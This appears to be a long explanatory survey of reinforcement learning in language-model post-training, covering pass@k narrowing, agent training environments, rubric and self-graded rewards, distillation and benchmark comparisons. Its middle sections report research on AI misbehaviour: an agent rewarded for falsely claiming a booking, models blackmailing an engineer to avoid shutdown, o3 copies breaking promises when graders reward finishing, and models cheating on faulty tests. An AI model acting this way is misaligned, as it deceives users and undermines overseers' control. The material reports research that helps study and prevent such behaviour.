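| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a similar base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guessing doesn't seem to explain why the base model solved more, because on the hardest problems it had a correct argument about as often as the trained model. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training makes a model more reliable at finding some of the solutions it could already find, but makes it lose others. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning, by contrast, raised pass@k at every k they tested.

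*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reproduced the main result with two smaller models. *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reported mixed results. Ordinary training on checkable answers improved pass@k on AIME at every k up to 1,024, but on the easier MATH-500 the starting model still scored higher at large k.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the narrowing but dispute what it means. If a model gets 1 attempt in 8 right on a problem, its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, which is effectively 1. More training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can concentrate the model on a few solutions, which may hurt it on other problems. Most ordinary training is on problems the model already sometimes solves, so pass@256 can fall overall even if the model has learned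 to solve some new ones.

They tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early on, but a larger number that it had solved became unsolvable. When they trained only on problems with no success in 8 attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. GRPO would learn nothing from a group of attempts that all failed, but with a reward of −1 for each wrong answer, training can still make those answers less likely. Training for too long did the most damage. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

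The Qwen results above look similar. By step 150, the model had made most of its gain in accuracy, and the range of problems it could solve given many attempts had hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 on Omni-MATH rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (June 2026), Bansal, Mohri and colleagues blamed supervised fine-tuning instead. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way, and trained the copies with reinforcement learning (GRPO), supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. On school maths problems, reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when applied directly to a base model, but after fine-tuning it raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. They suspect that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions,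 so reinforcement learning could do little more than refine them.

Reinforcement learning worked surprisingly early in the model's training. A copy trained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to 18%, although some runs on such early copies failed completely and the reported scores exclude them. Fine-tuning on about 23 solutions per problem expanded the range of problems the model could solve even more than reinforcement learning did, but few developers have that many good solutions.

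This doesn't refute Yue and colleagues, who also started from base models without fine-tuning in their maths experiments and still found narrowing. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32 attempts, while many of the earlier crossings came at tens or hundreds of attempts. Their models were also small and lightly trained, so many problems were still out of reach and training had more room to widen the range they could solve. A Qwen model that can already solve 96% of a test in 256 attempts can gain at most 4 percentage points on that measure.

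Part of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of 256 attempts 77% of the time, so a problem that looks newly solvable may have been solvable before, but only rarely. Raising the chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2 is, for practical purposes, a new ability to someone who can't check 1,000 answers, but it may not be one to a researcher who wants to know whether reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its pretraining.

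Experiments suggest that pretraining still sets much of the limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. Bansal and colleagues found that the more problems a base model could solve within a fixed number of attempts, the better it did after reinforcement learning. The training helped their small model much less on harder competition problems. Quadrupling the model's size raised its scores but did not increase the gain from reinforcement learning, while adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to its pretraining increased that gain substantially.

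## Agents trained in environments with mixed rewards, 2025 and 2026

A program can check the answer to a maths problem against the correct one, but an agent's work usually ends with a change to a file, a database or a website, and often with a customer's opinion of the result. Early agents rarely finished their tasks. According to Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), systems that could consistently finish long tasks appeared in the second half of 2024, as companies put more of their training into reinforcement learning. Developers then began to train models on whole tasks.

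### One rollout, from request to reward

Suppose an airline customer wants to move a flight from Friday to Saturday. To train an agent on this, a developer builds an environment with a copy of the booking system, some invented customers, a set of tools and a language model that plays the customer. A good rollout might go like this:

1. The agent looks up the booking.
2. It reads the fare rules and finds a $40 change fee.
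3. It searches for Saturday flights.
4. It tells the customer about the fee and waits for a reply.
5. It changes the booking and takes the payment.
6. It gives the customer the new departure time.

Software then scores the result in three ways. A program checks the final state of the database: the right flight, one payment of $40 and no changes to anybody else's booking. A model grader reads the conversation and applies a rubric with two criteria, whether the agent mentioned the fee before acting and whether it gave the new departure time. A reward model trained on human comparisons scores how pleasant the conversation was. The developer might combine the scores like this:

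reward = 0.7 × check + 0.2 × rubric + 0.1 × preference

The weights and the scores below are invented.

| Attempt | Check | Rubric | Preference | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the booking and mentions the fee, but is curt | 1 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.94 |
| Changes the booking without mentioning the fee, in a friendly tone | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.88 |
| Changes nothing but claims that it has, in a friendly tone | 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.29 |
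| Mentions the fee, then admits that it couldn't make the change | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The average is 0.56, so group-relative policy optimisation would make the first two attempts more likely and the other two less likely. But if a bug kept the Saturday flights from loading, every attempt would fail the check, and the false claim would score 0.29 while the honest admission scored 0.13. Training on this broken task would teach the agent to lie about bookings. The grader misses the lie because its input is only the conversation. The developer could add the log of tool calls to that input, or count the rubric and preference scores only when the check passes.

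### Two hundred and forty-nine turns, one reward

Real training tasks can be much longer. Lambert shows Microsoft AI's figures for a million rollouts from one day of a production run:

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Maths and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive coding | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
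| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

Sixteen attempts at a typical software engineering task add up to about 25 hours of running time. Lambert thinks that each such attempt probably contains millions of tokens, which take up memory. Attempts also finish at different times, so the developer has to either leave machines idle until the slow attempts finish or train on attempts that an older version of the policy began.

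With a single reward at the end, the policy can learn which of the 249 turns mattered only by comparing many rollouts. Suppose that running the tests before editing the code raises the success rate from 40% to 60%. Distinguishing that difference from chance at the 95% level takes about 46 rollouts with the step and 46 without it. For a step that raises success from 49% to 51%, it takes about 4,800 of each. At 93 minutes each, those 9,600 rollouts would need nearly 15,000 hours of running time. However, the same rollouts also provide information about every other step, and developers run them in parallel. Kourabi and Patel report that the system behind the Kimi models can run more than 10,000 environments at once.

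Scoring the steps separately reduces the problem. Meta's annotators did this for Llama 3 when they chose between single messages. But an agent can learn to pursue points for intermediate steps for their own sake. For example, an agent that earns a point for each booking it looks up may look up far more bookings than the task requires.

### What OpenAI disclosed in early 2025

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that used a web browser by looking at screenshots and controlling a mouse and keyboard. According to OpenAI's system card, its model, the Computer-Using Agent, learned to read the screen and click accurately through supervised learning, then learned to reason, correct its errors and handle unexpected events through reinforcement learning. Some of the data came from people demonstrating tasks on a computer. The model scored 38.1% on OSWorld, where Claude had scored 22.0%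 in its extended setting three months earlier.

Deep Research followed in February. It searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a report with references, much as WebGPT had done on a smaller scale. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. A reasoning model graded the responses against a known answer or, for more open-ended tasks, a rubric. The system card doesn't give the share of each kind of task.

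This was a big change from WebGPT, whose contractors compared the answers themselves. With Deep Research, people could focus on the tasks and grading standards, and a model could apply those standards to any number of attempts. A model also judged the tasks with known answers, which was much easier because it only had to recognise whether two answers matched.

### Kimi K2 grades itself

The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave a much fuller account in its July 2025 technical report on Kimi K2. To produce examples of tool use, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and created over 20,000 synthetic ones. Models then generated agents, tasks and users to go with them. Each task had a rubric, and Moonshot kept only the attempts that a model judged to have met it. For coding, Moonshot also ran the agents in real software environments.

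Moonshot then trained K2 with reinforcement learning, using automatic checks for maths, logic, code and many kinds of instruction. For requests that no program could check, such as creative writing, K2 compared pairs of its own responses using written rubrics. Moonshot had first trained this judging ability partly on preference data. During reinforcement learning, it kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, hoping this would also improve its judgement on tasks without them.

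A model that grades its own work might learn to reward its own habits. Moonshot tried to prevent the most obvious forms of this with rules against praising the user at the start of a response or explaining why the response was good. It also admitted that the rubrics could favour answers that sound confident when the question is uncertain. The updates on checkable tasks can't be relied on to fix that, because solving an equation correctly is quite different from judging when an essay should hedge.

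### Specialists distilled into one model

By 2026, developers were training several copies of one fine-tuned model, each in its own field and with its own rewards, and then using the copies as teachers for a single final model, the student. Lambert traces this new recipe to MiMo-V2-Flash, from the Chinese company Xiaomi, and lists DeepSeek V4, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and the latest GPT models among the others that use it.

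The student learns from its own attempts. It writes a response, and the teacher for that field calculates how likely it would have been to write each token. In the basic form of the method, the signal for a token is

Ψ = log π_teacher(token) − log π_student(token)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.60, Ψ is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher instead gives it 0.03, Ψ is −2.30. The average of Ψ over the student's own text is the negative of the KL divergence of the student from the teacher, so it is zero once the two agree.

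The teacher gives each token its own value, which helps a lot with credit assignment. The compute-intensive search for what works happens only once, during the specialist's training. Training specialists separately also lets a team stop a preference-trained writing model early while a coding model continues training for weeks.

The student learns its teachers' mistakes along with their skills. Because the student generates the text, it can also produce flawed text unlike anything a teacher saw in training, where the teacher's probabilities are a less reliable guide.

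### The market in environments

The essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* argues that a developer must be able to run the tasks used in this training over and over, in parallel, as well as check the results with a program. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a software project, but they can't all practise the same checkout on Amazon's real website, because Amazon would detect and block them. The essay offers this as an underrated reason why computer use improved more slowly than coding, although programs can check the results of both.

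Developers therefore buy copies of websites. Kourabi and Patel estimated in January 2026 that a copy often cost about $20,000 and that OpenAI had bought hundreds of them to train ChatGPT Agent. Even 900 copies at that price would cost only $18 million. Kourabi and Patel also counted more than 35 companies selling environments, most with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Anthropic was buying from over a dozen of them, probably to push prices down. OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall.

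Coding environments were in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel use SWE-rebench, a public project, to show how developers can make them automatically. It began with about 450,000 changes that programmers had submitted to open-source projects. For each suitable change, a language model worked out how to install the software, and the system ran the software's tests before and after the change. A task was valid only if at least one test failed before the change, every failing test passed after it, and nothing that had worked before stopped working. This left 21,336 tasks, or 4.7% of the original changes. Another project, SWE-smith, makes tasks by putting bugs into working code.

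Vendors that used to sell human labels have moved toward reinforcement learning as demand has shifted. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Scale AI's Chetan Rane said in February 2026 that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. These figures cover only one vendor, and several AI companies had stopped using Scale after Meta absorbed most of it. Rane also said that skills learned this way carry over to new situations only to a limited extent.

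### Where people still come in

People remain involved in training, but fewer of them compare responses. Kourabi and Patel report that people, often hired experts, still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some companies were trying to have models write them.

Users supply judgements too, often without meaning to. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, described in September 2025 how it trained its autocomplete model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, then

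expected reward of a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model learns to make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Cursor reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Kourabi and Patel think that user data of this sort let Cursor and its competitor Windsurf train competitive models without a large laboratory's resources.

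*OpenClaw-RL*, from March 2026, extends the idea to agents that hold conversations and use tools. The system trains on whatever follows an action, such as the user's reply or an error message. A model judges from this whether the action worked. If the user explains what the agent should have done, the system turns the correction into a hint, works out what the agent would have written if it had seen the hint, and trains the agent towards that. This gives feedback on single steps, which a reward at the end does not.

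A user's reaction is still a proxy for quality. A programmer can accept code with a bug in it, and a user who writes "thanks" may not have noticed that the agent booked the wrong flight. Training on this kind of signal was partly why the updated GPT-4o flattered users.

Much of this falls outside RLHF if the term means reinforcement learning whose reward comes from human judgements of what the model did:

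| What people contribute | What produces the reward | Is it RLHF? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of attempts | A reward model trained on them | Yes |
| Acceptances, rejections and replies | A formula, or a model that interprets the reply | Yes, though the users may not know it |
| Judgements used to train a model grader | The grader | Yes, at one remove |
| A written rubric | A model that applies it | No, this is AI feedback under human instructions |
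| A task and its check | A program | No |

It is hardest to say whether rubrics count as human feedback. An expert who writes "mention the fee before charging it" is judging every future attempt in advance, arguably better than a tired labeller judges the four-hundredth pair of responses. But no person looks at the attempts themselves, so if the model satisfies the rubric's wording in a way that annoys the customer, nobody marks it down.

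### Why chat feedback may not cover agents

Anthropic found a related gap in Claude 4. In its tests, the model acts as a company's email agent and learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude 4 and other companies' models sometimes tried to blackmail him. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why they did this.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the model's conduct in the email scenario. Anthropic's training in good behaviour might have accidentally rewarded such conduct, its training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the training in good behaviour might not have covered situations like this one. They settled mainly on the third. When Anthropic trained Claude 4, the vast majority of its data on being helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary chat RLHF data with no agentic tool use,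 which had been enough for models that people mostly talked to. The researchers think the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, it behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 further training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over scenarios about blackmail, research sabotage and framing somebody for a crime:

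| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with responses that also reason about ethics | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The data in the last row was all chat, with no tools, yet it worked as well as 28 times as much data built to resemble the test. So the right chat data can improve an agent's behaviour. Most of the effect came from having Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%.

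When Kutasov and colleagues chose the examples of good behaviour using scores from the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF, the result was even worse than the 15% they got with a model judge. They believe the reward model was no better than Claude at judging how an agent should act in such a situation.

Another experiment added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to chat environments that trained the model to refuse harmful requests. The tools were of no use for the requests, but misbehaviour in the agent scenarios still fell noticeably faster during training. This is fairly direct evidence that part of the problem was that the chat data was too narrow.

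The case against the other two explanations is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that behaviour kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that experiment used only environments meant to make the model harmless, so it can't rule out a bad effect from training on code or computer use. They don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. The wider problem also persisted. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

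### Siding with the grader

Besides cheating, a model trained against graders may learn to find out what the grader rewards and do that, whatever the developer or user intended. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, nobody can tell such a model by its behaviour from one that tries to do what they intended.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took copies of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run and fine-tuned them on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In one version, the documents described a grader that rewards one way of writing code and users who prefer another. A second version of the same model learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, defines the measure:

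grader gap = rate of the behaviour when the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate when the preferences are reversed

The gap is about zero for a model that ignores both parties and 100 points for one that always obeys the grader. The two parties need to disagree because a model might otherwise adopt a style merely from having just read so much about it.

Across 14 coding tests, later copies of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The difference was much smaller in comparisons without a grader, such as between users and OpenAI's leadership. The researchers then ran a more serious test, in which the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

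| Copy of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | When it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both cases the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late copy's honesty therefore depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to be rewarded.

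Højmark and colleagues checked the method by applying it to gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and to a version of it that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. The average gap on one coding style rose from 33 points in the original model to 86 in the trained version, as it should if the method works.

The o3 copies had no safety training, so these figures don't describe the o3 that people used. Fine-tuning a model on false documents also changes its behavior. In the early copy, both sets of documents made broken promises less common, probably by priming the model to be honest. The trend may also not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after its training on verifiable rewards, and found no such effect. Olmo 3 is smaller than o3 and probably had far less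 reinforcement learning, so both results could be right.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests that misbehaviour learned in training can stay confined to graded tasks. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find, many of them faulty or impossible. The model cheated readily, but on alignment tests unrelated to hacking or grading it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. Anthropic could get it to misbehave on these tests too by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader visible. The result is therefore less reassuring for agents than for ordinary conversations, because agents' work often looks a lot like a graded task.

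### How an unrewarded habit spreads

No developer sets out to reward attention to the grader. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how a habit can spread anyway, using an equation that biologists know as the Price equation. In its simplest form, for a small update,

change in how common a trait is ≈ size of the update × covariance of reward and trait

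For a trait that is either present or absent, and present in a share p of the rollouts, the covariance is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the trait − average reward without it)

Suppose an agent reads the grader's code in 20% of its rollouts, and succeeds in 60% of those and 40% of the rest. The covariance between reading the code and succeeding is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.032, so an update of size 1 should raise the habit from 20% to 23.2%. The exact solution to the RLHF objective with β = 1 gives 23.1%. At a starting share of 1% the covariance is only 0.002, so a rare habit can grow for a long time before anyone notices. A habit can grow even if it doesn't cause success, as long as it is more common in the rollouts that succeed. Soubki and colleagues found that estimates from their equation closely tracked the traits of models during training with group-relative policy optimisation.

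On a single set of tasks, the habit stops growing once every attempt succeeds, because the attempts no longer differ in reward. In this example, it levels off at 27%. New tasks start the growth again. If the habit carries over fully and gives the same advantage each time, ten successive sets of tasks would raise it from 20% to about 94%.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups. It predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If a million rollouts are split evenly across 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets 100,000 rollouts of practice. With 1,000 environments,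 the trick gets only 1,000 rollouts, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards still gets the full million. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety can make such reasoning dominant even if it is very rare at first.

Researchers have to name and measure a trait before they can apply either the equation or the framework, so both are better for explaining traits that researchers already suspect than for finding unsuspected ones. Neither shows that varied training is bad. Kutasov and colleagues got better behaviour from more varied safety training, which fits the same logic, because the strategy that worked throughout that training was the one Anthropic wanted.

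A model that predicts its graders well earns the same reward as a model that does what the developers intended. The covariance between reward and reward-seeking is therefore zero, and further training on those rewards gives neither kind of model an advantage.

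## How the gains from human feedback and from reasoning training compare

Developers now mix human judgements, rubrics and automatic checks in one training run, which makes their effects hard to separate. Older models are easier to study because their developers applied the methods in stages. Even for these models, researchers can't use a single score to decide which method achieved more. Human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer, while reasoning RL (reinforcement learning on checkable answers) trains it to reach correct ones, so a test of preference can miss a gain in correctness, or the reverse.

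The order of the stages also affects how much credit each one gets. Suppose an agent finishes a task only if it both handles the request properly and solves the underlying problem, and the two are independent. The percentages are invented.

| | Handles the request | Solves the problem | Finishes the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Human feedback only | 90% | 20% | 18% |
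| Reasoning RL only | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Both | 90% | 60% | 54% |

If human feedback comes first, it adds 16 points and reasoning RL then adds 36. In the opposite order, reasoning RL adds 4 points and human feedback then adds 48. Most developers trained an assistant first and added reasoning later, so comparing their successive products tends to make the gain from reasoning look larger.

### Models with nearly the same pretraining loss

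One way to isolate the effect of later training is to compare models whose base models are equally good. Kaplan did this in his post of 4 December 2026, comparing pretraining loss with a general measure of ability. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, so reinforcement learning can't affect it.

The measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains the method, which gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. In simplified form,

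expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 127 would score about 7%, one at 137 would score 35%, and one at 149 would score 86%. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 110, all three would score above 96%, so it would hardly distinguish them. Fitting many benchmarks together lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same ones.

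Epoch AI fixes the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Anthropic uses the same statistical model but adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few tests cover both its models and other companies', so its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, though the public index is still a useful check. The table combines Kaplan's scores, as IT之家 reports them, with scores Epoch AI calculated from September 2026 data.

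| Model | Loss of base model | Anthropic's index | Public index (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 (140.9–143.7) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly identical | 130 | 130 (fixed) |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly identical | 133 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) |
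| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly identical | 140 | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) |

(Claude 3.6 Sonnet is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The losses of the three Claude models are nearly identical to one another, not to those of OpenAI's models.)

On Anthropic's index, o1 scores 15.5 points more than GPT-4o and o3 scores 22 more, with almost no difference in loss. On the public index, these gains are 13.9 and 18.3 points. GPT-4.5, which had a clearly better base model, gained 10 points over GPT-4o, or 8.8 on the public index. If further reductions in loss raised the score at the same rate, a chat model would need a loss of about 0.84 to match o3. That is about 0.06 lower than GPT-4o's loss, or roughly three quarters of the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This estimate is crude because GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o probably also differed in their post-training.

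The Claude models show a smaller gain. Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, scored 3 points higher than its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first model with an extended reasoning mode, scored another 7 points higher. So post-training could still raise an ordinary assistant's score, though not always by much. For example, three versions of GPT-4o released between May and November 2024 scored 128.8, 129.1 and 129.4 on the public index.

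According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss sets something like a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound. Pachocki partly agrees, writing in OpenAI's post that reasoning in words greatly increases a model's abilities without reducing its loss.

### What the equal-loss comparison misses

Every model in the table had already been through assistant training, so the comparison leaves out RLHF's first and probably largest gain, the step from base model to assistant. It shows how much reasoning RL and other later changes improved an assistant, but not whether that improvement was larger or smaller than the one from RLHF.

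The public index also measures little of what RLHF aims to improve. Epoch AI includes only benchmarks with scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out rankings based on people's votes between two models. A friendlier or clearer assistant could win many more votes without scoring higher on the index. The single score hides differences between subjects as well. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) shows that Claude models have mostly done better in software engineering, and worse in maths, than their general scores would suggest.

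Reasoning models also write far more before they answer, so the 15.5 points combine the effects of training and of extra computing power per answer. Ord stressed that this computing power has to be paid for each time. Cutting o1's reasoning to GPT-4o's usual length would only partly separate the two effects, because o1 learned to work through problems at length and would do badly if stopped halfway. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also notes that the index scores came from different evaluation configurations.

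Equal loss doesn't prove that two models share a base, either. Two other pairs on the public index are closer matches:

| Ordinary assistant | Reasoning model | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1, 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct, 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking, 144.8 | 5.7 |

Both gains are less than half the gain from GPT-4o to o1. One reason is that the ordinary assistants had learned from reasoning models. DeepSeek had trained V3 partly on reasoning written by an early R1 model, and by March 2025 an updated V3 scored 137.1, only 2.6 points below the original R1. Comparing reasoning models with assistants that have learned by imitating them understates what reasoning RL contributed.

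According to Epoch AI, the best public scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. But Epoch counts every model after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so the faster trend also reflects better pretraining in 2026 and other improvements.

### What moved at each stage

Developers sometimes test the same model before and after a stage of training, which gives a cleaner comparison. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 Technical Report* compares GPT-4's base model with the RLHF version on the multiple-choice parts of a large set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%.

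That is strong evidence that RLHF added very little knowledge of the kind exams measure. But OpenAI showed the base model worked examples in the same format, which removed most of its disadvantage. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison for free-response questions, since its method probably favoured a model that could follow instructions. On TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, while the RLHF version did much better. When the base model gave an answer a probability of 80%, it was right about 80% of the time, but after post-training its probabilities were much less reliable.

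The Tülu 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 papers report scores after several stages of training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge which of two answers is better, so they only approximate human preferences. IFEval checks whether a model follows precise instructions, such as writing a required number of paragraphs. MATH and AIME test competition mathematics.

| Model and stage | What moved | What hardly moved or fell |
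|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, base model to RLHF | TruthfulQA, by a lot | Exams 73.7 → 74.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, preference training | AlpacaEval 12.4 → 33.5, IFEval 72.8 → 81.1, MATH 31.5 → 42.0 | Rare facts (PopQA) 29.3 → 29.3, BIG-Bench Hard 67.9 → 65.8 |
| Tülu 3 8B, verifiable rewards | School maths 84.3 → 87.6, MATH 42.0 → 43.7 | AlpacaEval 33.5 → 34.5, MMLU 68.7 → 68.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage (reasoning RL) | AIME 59.0 → 74.0, Codeforces rating 1,534 → 1,687 | IFEval 71.7 → 72.0, Arena-Hard 77.0 → 73.2 |
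| DeepSeek-R1, fourth stage (mixed rewards) | AlpacaEval 62.1 → 87.6, Arena-Hard 75.6 → 92.3, Codeforces rating 1,746 → 2,029 | AIME 78.1 → 79.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, general reinforcement learning | Internal tool-use test 70.4 → 85.5, IFEval 78.4 → 85.0 | AIME 81.9 → 81.4, LiveCodeBench 67.2 → 65.7 |

DeepSeek's results show the division most clearly. Reasoning RL in the second stage raised AIME by 15 points but did not change instruction-following. The fourth stage, which added preference rewards near the end, raised AlpacaEval by 25.5 points and AIME by 1.7. But the fourth stage was mostly further reasoning RL, so the preference rewards can't be credited with every gain in that row. The higher Codeforces rating, a measure of performance in programming contests, more likely came from the checks.

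Reasoning RL without any assistant training made R1-Zero excellent at solving maths problems but poor as an assistant. It scored 77.9% on AIME, close to the finished R1's 79.8%, but only 46.6% on IFEval and 24.7% on AlpacaEval, where R1 scored 83.3% and 87.6%.

Alibaba's general stage for Qwen3 covered more than 20 kinds of task. Its rewards came from fixed rules, comparisons with reference answers and a reward model trained on human preferences, so it was only partly RLHF. The slight fall in maths and coding scores, measured with reasoning mode on, began in the previous stage. Alibaba's researchers suspected that training on a wider range of tasks had weakened the model's specialised skills, and they accepted this to make it more versatile. The earlier reasoning stage had raised the largest Qwen3 model's AIME score from 70.1% to 85.1% in only 170 steps, using fewer than 4,000 problems.

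Tülu 3 fits this pattern less well. Preference training raised its MATH score by 10.5 points, while training on verifiable rewards added only 1.7. GPT-4o had rated the answers partly for truthfulness, so the preferences contained some information about which answers were right. The preference stage also came first, so it could make the easier gains. The verifiable-reward stage was small, and the model did not learn to reason at length as R1-Zero did, so the result is weak evidence of what reasoning RL can do at a larger scale.

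The reasoning version of Olmo 3, the Allen Institute's later model, went through the same three stages. Its AIME scores rose at every stage. Its AlpacaEval score rose during preference training, then lost roughly half of that gain during reinforcement learning on mostly checkable tasks. The preference pairs matched responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, and people did not choose between the responses, so this is evidence about preference training in general more than about human feedback.

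### Where reasoning did not please people more

When OpenAI introduced o1 in *Learning to reason with LLMs* in September 2024, it showed people difficult open-ended requests with anonymous answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, the first public version of o1, and asked which answers they preferred. They preferred o1-preview by a large margin for programming, data analysis and mathematical calculation, but not for some language tasks, such as personal writing.

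GPT-4o and o1-preview came out four months apart, and o1-preview scored 7 points higher on the public index. A gain of that size on tests evidently doesn't guarantee that people will like a model's letters better. OpenAI deliberately used hard prompts, and a sample of ordinary requests would probably have contained fewer problems where reasoning helps.

The result also depends on what people can notice, since a reader may like a well-phrased letter at once but miss a subtle error in a data analysis. People's preference for o1-preview in technical subjects therefore does not measure how much more often it was right. o1-preview was also an early model, so its weak result for writing may come from how little effort had gone into training it to write. DeepSeek later raised R1's scores on simulated preference tests without losing its reasoning ability.

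Still, OpenAI has kept the divide in its products. In May 2026 it released GPT-5.5 Instant, which scores 143.6 on the public index, about the same as o1 and 15 points below the main GPT-5.5. OpenAI presumably judged that a quick reply matters more than those 15 points in many conversations.

### Converting the gains into compute

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply pretraining compute to get the same improvement without the technique. They estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

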